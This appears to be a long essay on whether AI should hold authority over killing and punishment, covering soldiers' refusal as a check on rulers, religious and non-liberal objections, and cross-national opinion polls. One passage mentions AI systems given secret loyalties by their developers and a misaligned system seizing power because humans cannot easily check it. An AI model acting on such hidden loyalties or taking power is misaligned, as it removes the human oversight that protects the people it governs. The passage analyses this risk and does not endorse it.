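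If the governor had four hundred armed drones, he would need perhaps a dozen people to operate and maintain them, and he could choose those people for their loyalty and pay them well. A technician would load a target profile, such as anyone inside the square after six o'clock, and an officer would enter a code. Unlike soldiers, the drones would not deliberately aim high or hold back because a relative was in the square. The governor might not even have to launch them, since Human Rights Watch warns that the threat of such weapons alone could frighten people out of protesting.

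*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two restraints on a government's use of force against its own people. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Security forces can also refuse particular orders, collectively or individually. The paper argues that AI weakens both restraints, and that better surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before crowds gather. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers, and called this a greater long-term risk than imprecise weapons.

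It is unclear how often soldiers refuse orders to kill, and one person's refusal does not always prevent the killing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other officers led the troops in, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Thumfart (2023), in *The democratic offset*, raises a similar objection to Heyns's account of human killing. Heyns wrote that the use of force by one individual against another has always been intensely personal, which Thumfart finds "oddly romantic" after a century of industrialised war and genocide.

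People with guns also do not always refuse orders for good reasons. When rebel troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, senior German officers refused to defend the elected government. The coup collapsed within days, largely because workers went on strike and civil servants refused to take orders from the rebels.

These cases weaken premise 2, but they do not defeat the argument, because a ruler is restrained whenever he cannot rule out refusal, however rare it is. The governor with the battalion has to allow for the chance of a mutiny even if every soldier would have obeyed.

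A bigger difficulty for opponents of AI authority is that the argument from refusal depends on how many people a ruler needs and how easily he can replace them, rather than on whether a human makes each decision to kill. Suppose that ten officers at consoles look carefully at each person in the square and approve every shot. Humans make every decision to kill, so this is not AI authority, and their control may be as meaningful as any campaigner could ask for. Yet the governor needs only ten loyal officers and a few technicians where he once needed four hundred soldiers, and most of the restraint on him has gone. Conversely, an army could let a machine choose targets and still need hundreds of willing people to transport, arm and guard it. A rule that a human must approve each killing therefore does not guarantee that a ruler will need many people or find them hard to replace.

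### The duty to disobey

Refusing an unlawful order is sometimes a legal duty. Under Rule 155 of customary international humanitarian law, the part of the law of war that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, superior orders do not excuse a subordinate who knew an act was unlawful, or who should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. Thumfart notes disagreement about how much this covers. On a narrow reading it may cover only genocide and crimes against humanity, and much depends on how much law a soldier knows. The rule also concerns armed conflict, so a soldier in the square would usually have to rely on his country's law and human rights law.

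Military manuals in several countries, including Belgium, Britain, India, South Africa, Côte d'Ivoire and Kuwait, a monarchy ruled by an emir, contain a duty to disobey illegal orders. The French and Cameroonian manuals are more cautious and require subordinates to state their objections. The range of countries with this duty is some evidence against the claim that only liberal democracies recognise it, although a manual does not show how Kuwait would treat an officer who acted on it.

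That point is central to Thumfart's case. Under authoritarian rule, disobedience is far riskier, and people have no chance to practise it in public life during peacetime. He concludes that human control is only worth demanding under democratic conditions, because elsewhere the person in control is unlikely to contest anything. If he is right, it makes little difference to protesters whether an autocrat sends soldiers or drones against them.

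Thumfart is probably right that soldiers refuse less often where refusal means prison or worse, but that does not mean the possibility of refusal is worth less there. An autocrat who orders troops to shoot protesters may have only those troops to worry about, whereas an elected governor also has to worry about courts, newspapers and the next election. Removing the possibility of refusal, however unreliable, therefore does the most harm to people who have no other protection. Thumfart himself cites an example from a closed regime, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly doubted a satellite warning of an American nuclear strike. Nothing in Soviet public life had encouraged Petrov to question what he was told.

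Engineers might instead build refusal into the machines. Drawing on work by Grimal and Pollard, Thumfart suggests that a military system could warn its operator that an order is probably illegal, or block the order. It might do this more reliably than a conscript, because it feels no pressure from comrades and has no salary to lose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* expresses a similar hope that AI systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite.

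Whether a drone can refuse an order depends on who chooses its settings. A governor who expects to need drones against protesters will buy a model without built-in refusal or tell his engineers to disable it. The feature restrains him only if someone else controls the settings, perhaps a court he cannot dismiss or a foreign supplier. Liberal democracies have institutions that could do this, at least in principle, but closed autocracies mostly do not, so the case against automating force is stronger for the people living under them.

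Premises 1 to 5 are about how power works, and an autocrat could agree with all of them. To accept the argument, a person must also accept premise 6, that people's safety matters even when their ruler thinks otherwise. Someone can believe this without believing in individual rights, elections or independent courts, and a mother with a son in the square needs no political theory to believe it. The provincial official would probably reject premise 6. He thinks that soldiers who disobey are mutineers, and he may see a force that cannot mutiny as an improvement.

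### What automated force offers an autocrat, and what it risks

An autocrat has good reasons to want an automated force. The armed men around him could remove him, so he buys their loyalty with money and promotions and pays one security service to spy on another. With automated forces, he could stop doing both. He may also share Arkin's view that machines would behave better than frightened soldiers, and think that his subjects would benefit.

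Elected leaders can feel the same temptation, because it comes from wanting power and needing other people's help to get or keep it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy, because it would no longer have to win over soldiers and officials.

But Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, for several reasons. The technology crosses borders easily and exposes every state to hacking. Nobody can jail or threaten an AI agent, so police cannot frighten it into confessing or complying as they can a human suspect. AI agents can imitate loyalty to the nation or the party but cannot feel it. Many of these regimes also lack elections and justify their rule by economic growth, and AI may raise output while leaving large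 numbers of people unemployed and angry.

The point about punishment is weaker than it looks. A ruler punishes soldiers to make them do what they would rather not do, but he needn't threaten a machine that reliably does what he wants. Threats would matter only if the machine became unpredictable, though Veitch expects that it will. Feigned loyalty is also not new to autocrats, who have long received it from courtiers.

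, Depending so heavily on a single system would be new. Generals distrust one another, so a ruler can usually find one who will inform on the rest, but four hundred drones running the same software could all turn on him at once. The cause might be a foreign intelligence service, an unnoticed flaw or the engineers themselves. *AI-enabled coups* discusses systems whose developers have given them secret loyalties to a particular person. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper adds that anyone who takes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check. This would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, to take power for itself.

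A ruler might sincerely oppose AI authority, and insist that a human decide every use of force, because AI could place lethal power beyond his control. If he wanted to kill the protesters in the square, he could satisfy his own rule by putting ten trusted officers at the consoles, each able to halt the drones or shut them down. This would keep the drones under his control, but it wouldn't protect the protesters because the officers answer to him.

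The ruler's objection would also disappear if engineers could prove to him that the drones would obey him and nobody else. He would then have no further use for the officers, who are the only people left who might refuse. As a ruler's control over the machines improves, he has less reason to keep humans involved, and the people he rules are in greater danger.

The worry applies less well to prison sentences. A sentencing program cannot overthrow a ruler, and he can quickly cancel any sentence he dislikes. The program may even increase his control, since local judges use their discretion in ways he never hears about. On this reasoning, an autocrat should be warier of automated weapons than of automated courts, although China tells its judges that AI may only assist them.

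### The ruler's interest and everyone else's

A ruler may therefore insist on human control without any concern for his people. If he defends automated force instead, his people may still be horrified by it but unable to say so safely.

People's interests can also differ from their opinions. Someone who lives under an autocrat has an interest in his soldiers being human, because human soldiers might one day refuse to shoot her. She may still prefer machines. If the police extort money from her shop every month, a machine that takes no bribes could seem like a relief. If the army has conscripted her son, she may want a drone to go to the front in his place, and in a war against a foreign invader she might be right to want that.

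People also differ in how much they benefit from soldiers' ability to refuse orders. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, a government has to be careful with the part of the population that its security forces come from. An ethnic minority that the army does not recruit gets little benefit from this. Its members may have seen human soldiers burn their villages enthusiastically, and they have less reason than the majority to expect a human soldier to spare them.

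## Grounds for the objection outside liberal thought

The provincial official is imaginary, but many real people also reject some or all of the four liberal commitments. They have old traditions of thought about who may kill and who may judge, and in a few of these traditions, authorities have already ruled on AI. Some of their grounds rule out any AI authority, while others rule out only AI that judges badly or acts outside the proper hierarchy.

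### Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has one of the most developed positions, and Catholics have an authority, the pope and the offices under him, that can settle what the position is. The fullest statement is the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved. Its case against autonomous weapons comes down to this:

1. Only a human person can be morally responsible, because only a person has an inner life in which to answer to God.
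2. A decision to take a life requires moral judgement by someone who is responsible for it.
3. A machine can calculate but cannot make moral judgements.
4. No machine should therefore choose to take a human life.

The Holy See restated premise 3 in a paper of 19 November 2026 for the Geneva weapons conference. According to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, it wrote that machines can "make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people.

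This objection resembles the philosophers' argument from moral judgement, but learning systems do not weaken it. If conscience belongs only to creatures answerable to God, even excellent performance would not show that a machine has one. The objection therefore applies to any AI with authority over life-and-death decisions.

The Catholic objection also covers decisions about prisoners. In 2024 Pope Francis spoke to G7 leaders about programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home (reprinted in the International Association of Judges' *Pope Francis' warning on AI and Justice*). He complained that such programs can draw on a prisoner's ethnic origin and credit rating, and Vatican News (2024) reported his view that algorithms are "neither objective nor neutral". Better data might answer that complaint, but not the one in *Antiqua et nova*, that algorithms must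 not exclude mercy or "the hope that people are able to change". Even if a score is accurate for prisoners with the same record as a group, a Catholic will still think that each of them is free to change.

Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, has explicitly named liberty as a concern. UNN's *Machines are tools* reports an October 2026 address in which he said that decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" must always remain subject to human oversight. El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026) adds his warning that legal personality for AI would hide human responsibility and leave victims facing a faceless entity. Leo required the oversight to be effective and informed, but his encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica humanitas*, is stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence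 in War* (2026) quotes it as ruling out the delegation of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". The "or" means that this also excludes automated machines whose workings everyone understands.

### Islamic law

Muslim jurists tend to begin with the role of the judge. The Qur'an forbids taking a life that God has made sacred except by right, and in a criminal case a qualified judge has to establish that right. Scholars in Iran, where clerics outrank elected politicians, have asked whether an AI system could be that judge.

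Masoudian, Kazemi and Arabshirazi (2025), in *AI Robot Judges and Judicial Decision-Making*, concede that neither the Qur'an nor the sayings of the Prophet deal directly with robot judges, so they reason from general principles. Their argument against robot judges is that God's commands and prohibitions are addressed to human beings alone. They conclude that God assigned judgeship to humans and that a robot is unfit for the responsibilities of the role. They therefore consider a robot's judgment illegitimate, even if a human judge would have reached the same one. They apply this to the whole judicial process, from the first investigation to carrying out the sentence. But they think judges should use AI as an assistant, and Ezadi Fard (2023) agrees, citing its memory and capacity to process information.

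The objection is less absolute among Shia jurists than in the Catholic view. In *Mandatory sentence of artificial intelligence usage as a judge*, Tabatabaee and Binesh Behnia (2023) collected the opinions of contemporary jurists of the Imami school, the main branch of Shia Islam, and found them divided. Some forbid the AI that exists now from acting as a judge. Asked about a future system with every human ability, some would still forbid it, while others thought that permission was "not unlikely". Tabatabaee and Binesh Behnia, who work in a theocracy, side with permission, which makes them more open to an AI judge than the pope is. They read the sources as forbidding inadequate AI.

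The traditional qualifications for a judge include sanity, learning and justice, and most Shia jurists have added being male. Iranian women still cannot pass sentence. The case against AI judges is therefore part of a broader body of reasoning about who is fit to judge, in which the equality of persons plays no part. A liberal can agree that AI should not judge while rejecting this list of qualifications.

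### Humane judgement in Confucian thought

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, once talked to a king who had seen an ox trembling on its way to slaughter and had ordered a sheep killed instead. The king's subjects thought he was saving money. Mencius told him that he had spared the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep, and that humane government begins with this kind of sympathy. If Mencius is right, a ruler should not give AI authority over life-and-death decisions, because then nobody ever sees the person who is to die.

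Mencius also argued that a ruler who blames famine deaths on the harvest is like someone who stabs a man and then blames the weapon. He advised rulers to ignore courtiers who call for an execution. Even when the whole country calls for it, the ruler should look into the case and kill the man only if he finds that he deserves it. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his circle, include advice to a new judge to feel sorrow and pity when he finds the truth of a crime, and to take no pleasure in his success. This advice applies to lesser punishments too.

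Mencius's views on war are harder to apply to autonomous weapons. He accepted wars to punish a tyrant, if someone with the proper authority led them, and he expected the tyrant's subjects to welcome a humane army with food and drink. Those subjects might well be grateful for drones too, if the drones hit only the tyrant's guards and spared the fields. If their welcome is the test, it may rule out only drones that kill indiscriminately.

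A modern worry is that people who hand moral tasks to machines lose the skill to perform them. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discusses it in *Rituals and Machines* (2019) and looks to Confucian ritual for a remedy. The loss would be serious for Confucians, who hold that a magistrate becomes humane partly by doing a magistrate's work. This is a reason not to hand most cases to machines, but it doesn't rule out handing over a single case.

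The Confucian objection comes close to forbidding AI authority as such, but it depends on a humane person being available to replace the machine. In Mencius's story of the ox and the sheep, a ruler who felt nothing for the animals would gain no authority by looking at them. Applying the story to algorithms is a present-day interpretation that other readers could reject, and Confucianism has no central authority to settle the matter.

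### Buddhist non-harm and intention

Buddhists undertake not to take life, and the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of verses, extends this to causing others to kill. In Buddhist ethics, an act is good or bad chiefly because of the intention behind it. A soldier who launches a drone at a trench intends deaths, so he has killed, whatever the drone does after launch. Fifth-century Buddhist commentators counted several kinds of killing at a distance as breaches of the precept, including giving an order, throwing a missile and setting a fixed device such as a trap.

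On this view, an autonomous weapon is like a trap that can move. Using one is wrong because killing is wrong, and the same is true of using a rifle. A Buddhist objection specific to AI authority would have to come from the exceptions to the rule against killing.

A well-known Buddhist story comes from the Mahayana, the branch most common in East Asia. A ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder five hundred passengers, and kills him out of compassion, partly to spare the robber the consequences of so great a crime. The captain is ready to suffer in hell for it. The story excuses him because he has compassion and accepts that he will suffer for the killing. A machine has no compassion and faces no such suffering, so the excuse never applies to it. The Mahayana philosopher Nagarjuna similarly told a king to punish offenders with compassion, as a parent corrects a child, and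 to treat prisoners well until their release.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom takes a more hopeful view of machines. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), he proposes a standard he calls machine enlightenment, which requires a system to excel ethically as well as technically. A Buddhist who believed that a machine could meet this standard might object to life-and-death decisions only when they were made by machines that had not met it.

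Human Rights Watch mentions a 2023 statement in which Buddhist, Christian and Muslim groups called for "urgent united action against killer robots". This is evidence that some believers in all three religions reach the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence about the religions as a whole, because groups that dislike a campaign do not sign its statements.

### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is an ethical idea from southern Africa, which people often explain with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, made it famous as a reason to prefer reconciliation to revenge. Several judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court, including Yvonne Mokgoro, also appealed to ubuntu when the court abolished the death penalty in *S v Makwanyane* in 1995.

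A crime damages the relations between the offender, the victim and everyone around them. Imprisoning the offender removes him from the community for a time, and the people who do this have to live with him afterwards or with his family. The objection to AI is that a program is not party to any of these relations and cannot be reconciled with anyone. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) gives a reason to think that progress in AI would not change this. It contrasts ubuntu with a Western tradition that makes reason the mark of a person. If reason does not make someone a person, better reasoning would not bring a machine closer to being one.

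The objection from ubuntu forbids AI authority as such. It applies better to AI sentencing in court than to armed drones, because it depends on a shared community, and a drone and the armed man it targets do not share one. A believer in ubuntu can answer that the community includes all of humanity, but then the objection applies to the war itself before it applies to the drone.

Owuamanam (2026) raises a different worry about war in *The machines must not choose who dies*. He is a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in the Global South, and he argues that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it. This objection is about unequal power and does not depend on ubuntu or Catholic theology. He also thinks that no autonomous system should select and attack a person without meaningful human control.

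### The party-state

In 1938 Mao Zedong wrote that the Party commands the gun, and that the gun must never command the Party. The Chinese army still belongs to the Communist Party on this principle. Applied to AI, the reasoning would be roughly the following:

1. The Party alone may direct the use of force and punishment.
2. It does so through officials whom it can appoint, discipline and remove.
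3. A machine cannot be a disciplined official.
4. Command over force and final judgement must therefore stay with officials.

Masoudian and colleagues note that reforms beginning in 2014 made Chinese judges responsible for their decisions for life. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and that whoever makes the ruling is responsible for it.

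"However far the technology advances" is as categorical as anything the popes have written, but the reason behind it is quite different. The instruction rests on a hierarchy in which judges answer to the court and the court answers to the Party. Premises 1 and 2 therefore rule out only AI that operates outside that hierarchy. If the Party came to trust a system and made a named official answerable for its settings, it could change the instruction without giving up any principle.

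The Communist Party doesn't speak for everyone in China. The legal scholar Xu Zhangrun, whom Tsinghua University dismissed in 2020, has attacked what he calls "big data totalitarianism". In *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, Tao Dongfeng, a professor of Chinese literature, fears a ruler who no longer needs propaganda or threats because an implanted chip secures absolute loyalty. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, the China scholar who introduces the essay, describes Tao's writing as leaning towards political liberalism and notes that he works mostly with foreign examples. His argument is therefore Chinese but neither Confucian nor communist. It also shows that an objection based on liberal ideas can have a following where the government rejects those ideas, although nobody can say how large a following when its members risk their jobs by speaking.

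### An execution with nobody in the room

Suppose a human court has convicted a man of murder and sentenced him to death, and every appeal has failed. On the day of the execution, a machine confirms his identity, checks that the file is complete and gives the injection, with no official present. The machine has never made a mistake, including in this case.

A Catholic will condemn an execution by machine, but mostly because it is an execution. In 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching, to call the death penalty inadmissible, so a human executioner would not make it acceptable. Using a machine adds a further objection because, if the condemned man has changed in prison, nobody in the room could notice and stop the execution.

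A jurist following Iranian law would first ask about the victim's family. Under the rules of retribution for murder, the family may insist on the execution, accept compensation or forgive the murderer, whose reform matters only if it affects their decision. Families have forgiven men already on the gallows, and a machine that carried out the execution at a set time would take away that last chance to forgive. Masoudian and colleagues would also object that carrying out a sentence is part of the judicial process, which God reserved for humans. Both objections weaken if the machine waits for a judge's order and the family's final decision, because it is then an instrument.

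For a Chinese official, the important decision comes before the execution, when the Supreme People's Court reviews the sentence and its president signs the order. Chinese law requires a court officer to check the prisoner's identity, ask for his last words and suspend the execution if there may have been an error, but this is a rule of procedure. If the machine is more reliable at catching errors and an official is accountable for it, the party-state principle gives no reason to require the officer's presence.

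If the same machine also passed the sentence, the Catholic would still object, and the Iranian jurist would object to any system that exists today. The Supreme People's Court forbids it. The three agree on who must judge but disagree about whether a person has to be there at the end. They also differ in what could change their minds. Tabatabaee and Binesh Behnia might be persuaded by a machine with a mind equal to a human one, and a decision by the Party would be enough for the official, but nothing an engineer could build would persuade the pope.

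### The same books on the other side

A sceptic can say that this proves very little, because old traditions are so large that a reader can also find support in them for the opposite conclusion.

China offers the best examples. The thinkers whom later scholars grouped together as Legalists distrusted the personal judgement that Confucians prized. Han Fei, in the third century BC, wanted rulers to apply fixed laws without exception, so that even a mediocre ruler could keep order. Shen Dao, a century or so earlier, praised drawing lots to divide property. He explained that lots are no wiser than people, but whoever gets a bad share does not know whom to resent. Sparrow thinks it intolerable that nobody should answer for a death, whereas Shen Dao would have seen an advantage in having nobody to blame. Confucians also disagreed among themselves. Xunzi, in the third century BC, held that people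 create order and that laws cannot do so alone. In the seventeenth century Huang Zongxi, a fierce critic of autocracy, argued the reverse, putting good laws before good people.

Other traditions also contain material that could be used against the objection. A saying of the Prophet forbids a judge to rule while angry, which an advocate of AI judges could cite. Islamic jurists also have a maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, and a general whose cities are under bombardment is likely to invoke it to justify AI weapons. Anyone who believes in ubuntu owes solidarity to victims, including the next victims of a murderer whom a sentimental judge releases. In the *Mahavamsa*, a Buddhist chronicle from Sri Lanka, monks comfort a king after a war by telling him that he has really killed only one and a half people, since the rest were unbelievers.

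The sceptic can add that modern spokesmen for these traditions have absorbed the language of human rights. *Antiqua et nova* invokes human rights and a right to privacy, whereas nineteenth-century popes denounced liberty of conscience. The South African judges who cited ubuntu were interpreting a constitution with a bill of rights. Pope Leo claimed that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines betrays principles that safeguard "every civilization", but he called them the principles of humanism, according to News Ghana's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Delegating Military Decisions to Artificial Intelligence*. If these spokesmen agree because they have all learned from liberals, their agreement is not independent support.

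One fairly simple test of whether an argument depends on liberal thought is whether it still reaches its conclusion without any premise about individual rights. The Catholic argument does, because premise 1 is about conscience and God. The Iranian argument does too, because its decisive premise is about whom God was addressing, and so does Mencius's, since he had no rights to appeal to. Ubuntu is a doubtful case. The idea is older than South Africa's constitution, but the judges in *Makwanyane* used it alongside rights to life and dignity, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to their decision by itself. Botswana counts *botho*, the Setswana word for the same idea, among its national principles but has kept the death penalty.

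The charge of selective reading is harder to answer. One could use the same method to show that Christian, Islamic and Confucian writers agree that women should not be judges, and very few people who oppose killer robots would want to rely on that. The agreement would still be real, since men in all three traditions believed this and kept women from becoming judges. Finding a shared verdict shows what people have believed, but doesn't establish that they were right.

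The strength of the evidence also depends on who interpreted each tradition. Popes with the authority to define Catholic teaching gave the Catholic verdict, and the country's highest court gave the Chinese one. The Iranian scholars are trained to interpret their sources, and they disagree in print. These verdicts are facts about the traditions, regardless of what an outsider might prefer to find in the texts. For Confucian, Buddhist and ubuntu ethics, the verdict rests on individual scholars and on inferences from texts written by people who never imagined the question, so the sceptic has a much stronger case there.

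Even an authoritative religious verdict may have little influence on believers. In 2016, voters in the Philippines, most of them Catholic, elected a president who had promised to have drug dealers killed.

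## What people in different countries say about AI that kills

Popes and jurists can settle what their traditions teach, but only surveys can show whether ordinary people agree. Most surveys on the subject are about weapons, and their results depend so much on how the question is worded that an advocate could find a figure to support almost any claim.

### The Ipsos polls

In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch commissioned the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Interviewees read that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that, unlike present-day drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and then said how they felt about using them in war. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019),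 an average of 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour and the rest were unsure. In a similar poll in January 2017, 56% were opposed.

Ipsos asked the same question in 28 countries two years later, and average opposition was again 61% (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). The table's middle column shows the country figures for that round, taken from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. The last column shows how many of the 2018 opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill".

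| Country | Opposed, 2018 | Opposed, 2020–21 | Opponents citing a moral line, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 73% | 54% |
| Hungary | 74% | 70% | 81% |
| South Korea | 74% | 65% | 63% |
| Germany | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Sweden | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| China | 60% | 53% | 67% |
| Russia | 59% | 58% | 70% |
| France | 59% | 47% | 85% |
| South Africa | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| United States | 52% | 55% | 70% |
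| Japan | 48% | 59% | 65% |
| Brazil | 46% | 62% | 54% |
| Israel | 41% | 53% | 50% |
| India | 37% | 36% | 66% |

Opposition in this table does not follow regime type. In 2018, it was more common in China and Russia than in the United States. It was strongest in Turkey, with Hungary close behind. In both countries, elected leaders had spent years bringing courts and newspapers under their control. India, which holds the world's largest elections, was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents.

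The moral objection, that machines should not be allowed to kill, was also about as common in China as in the United States. Multiplying the share who opposed the weapons by the share of opponents who gave this reason yields about 40% of the Chinese sample and 36% of the American one. But this answer is hardly a reason, since it restates the opposition. A nun, a liberal lawyer and a Chinese party official could all choose it for different reasons. The other options were that the weapons would be illegal, unaccountable, too expensive or liable to technical failures. None mentioned God, honour, individual rights or who commands the army, so the answers can't show whether people in the two countries share a moral principle or oppose the weapons on different grounds.

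Worries about technical failure differed sharply between countries. Among opponents, 59% in China mentioned it, compared with 19% in the United States and 17% in Turkey. Better engineering might therefore win over more opponents in China than in the United States. But people could give several reasons, so some Chinese opponents who mentioned technical failure might still object on moral grounds even if the weapons were reliable.

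Over two years, opposition rose by 16 points in Brazil and fell by 12 in France. These changes are too large to reflect shifts in moral belief. The later poll included people aged up to 74, while the earlier one stopped at 64. Older people are more often opposed, but the age difference cannot explain changes in opposite directions. In France, 30% were unsure in the later poll, and about two thirds of those with an opinion were opposed, compared with 75% across all 28 countries, according to Human Rights Watch. Many people were probably forming a view on the spot, so a gap of seven or eight points between two countries means little.

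The samples also differ in how well they represent each country. Ipsos recruits online and warns that its respondents in China, Russia, India, Turkey, Brazil and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The table therefore compares roughly the whole German public with the better-connected part of the Chinese public. If urban graduates are more liberal than their compatriots, as they often are, the polls make China look more like Germany than it is.

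In the autumn of 2024 Ipsos polled another 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International, this time without Russia. Its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the samples but gives no results. A YouGov poll reported by Human Rights Watch found that 73% of respondents wanted their own country to work for a ban, but all ten countries were European. An early survey described in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* deserves even less weight, because it collected answers in 14 languages from just over a thousand people in 54 countries, or about twenty per country.

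### Stories about robots

Some people explain national differences by the stories children grow up with. Japanese children had Astro Boy, a kindly robot hero Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s. Americans had *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military AI tries to exterminate humanity. In the French film *Alphaville* (1965), a computer governs a city where people die for showing emotion. India has an old Buddhist legend about mechanical warriors that guard the Buddha's relics. It also has the Tamil blockbuster *Enthiran* (2010), in which an inventor offers his android to the army. An examiner rejects it after showing that it would stab its own maker if ordered to.

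These stories do not predict Japanese opinion well. Only 14% of Japanese polled in 2018 supported autonomous weapons, the same share as in Germany and well below the 24% in the United States. Affection for robots evidently does not lead to enthusiasm for armed ones, and Hiroshima and a constitution that renounces war may influence the Japanese more than cartoons do. The Japanese also disagree among themselves. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes a chapter by Bernhard Seidl on how public debate in Japan both legitimises and contests these weapons.

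India, where *Enthiran* was a hit, showed the most support for autonomous weapons in the poll. Every country has stories about good and bad robots, so it is too easy to choose the one that fits after seeing the results. Someone could still defend the theory by using the mechanical guards in the legend to explain India's support, or *Alphaville* to explain why 85% of French opponents gave the moral reason.

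### Six military uses in nine countries

In a larger set of questions, Jungherr and colleagues separated weapons from other military AI, and general principles from particular uses. Ipsos interviewed 9,000 internet users for them between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, so they could not quietly adjust them to fit the results. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"):

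- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes;
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat;
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications;
- identifying possible targets for future air strikes;
- suggesting ways to attack while a battle is going on;
- running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In all nine countries, people rated the autonomous defence system lowest of the six uses. They also rated the three lethal uses, on average, below the three non-lethal ones. Ratings fell most steeply when AI both used lethal force and acted without a human. This ranking is the survey's best evidence that people in different countries share a concern about giving AI the authority to kill.

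Only the British average for the defence system fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale. On average, people in the other eight countries found the system more appropriate than not. Jungherr and colleagues at one point mistakenly give the middle of the scale as 3.5.

The researchers also asked people to rate, again from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with three statements against autonomous weapons. One was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows the average answers next to the ratings of the defence system, along with a score for how much good people expect AI to do for society.

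| Country | Machines should never decide | Defence system is appropriate | Expected benefits of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 | 4.45 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 | 4.37 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 | 4.25 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 | 4.69 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.24 |

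Jungherr and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses. The typical national average was about 0.3 points from the overall average, while the typical person was about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Being Finnish or Chinese, for example, is therefore a weak predictor of what someone thinks of military AI.

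The share of variation between countries could be small even if regime type mattered a great deal, because eight of the nine places are democracies. If all eight had the same average and China's were 0.8 points higher, that would be a large effect of living in China, yet the share would still be about 5%. The reported figure also covers all six uses, most of which do not give AI any authority to kill.

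The other 95% is more promising for testing the dependence claim. A researcher could ask people in each country how much they value each of the four liberal commitments, and check whether those who value them most are also most opposed to letting machines kill. Jungherr and colleagues instead asked about AI, military force, the great powers and the international order, so their survey can show that Chinese and German respondents differ, but not whether liberal values are the reason.

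### Germany, Taiwan and China

Germany's average on the statement that machines should never decide about life and death is 0.68 points above China's. A rough comparison with Taiwan suggests that liberal democracy does not explain the whole gap. Taiwan has free elections and independent courts, but its average is 0.46 points below Germany's, about two thirds of the gap between Germany and China, and only 0.22 points above China's.

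This counts against the simplest version of the dependence claim, in which a democratic government is enough to produce the German level of agreement. But the fraction depends on the statement and the countries compared. On whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, the gap between Germany and Taiwan is only about 43% of the gap between Germany and China, and Taiwan's average of 5.36 is higher than the American 5.15. Across all three statements, the United States averages 5.44, Taiwan 5.37 and China 5.08. The gap between the United States and Taiwan is therefore only about a fifth of the gap between the United States and China, so in this comparison Taiwan looks like an ordinary democracy.

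Even the two-thirds figure would not show that Chinese culture is responsible. Taiwan also differs from Germany in other ways, including that it faces a possible invasion, makes many of the world's advanced chips, and has a public that expects more good from AI. The remaining gap of 0.22 between Taiwan and China could come from their regimes, or from differences in wealth, schooling and news. Many older Taiwanese also grew up under martial law, which ended in 1987. If regimes shape these beliefs, younger Taiwanese should be closer to the Germans than older Taiwanese are, but with only 1,000 respondents the comparison would be rough.

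A difference of 0.22 is larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size, but differences in translation could also produce it. Ipsos translated the German questionnaire into English, then from English into the other languages. Translated literally, the ends of the agreement scale are "strongly oppose" and "strongly endorse" in the mainland Chinese version, and "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" in the Taiwanese one. Someone who mildly disagrees with a statement may still hesitate to say they oppose it.

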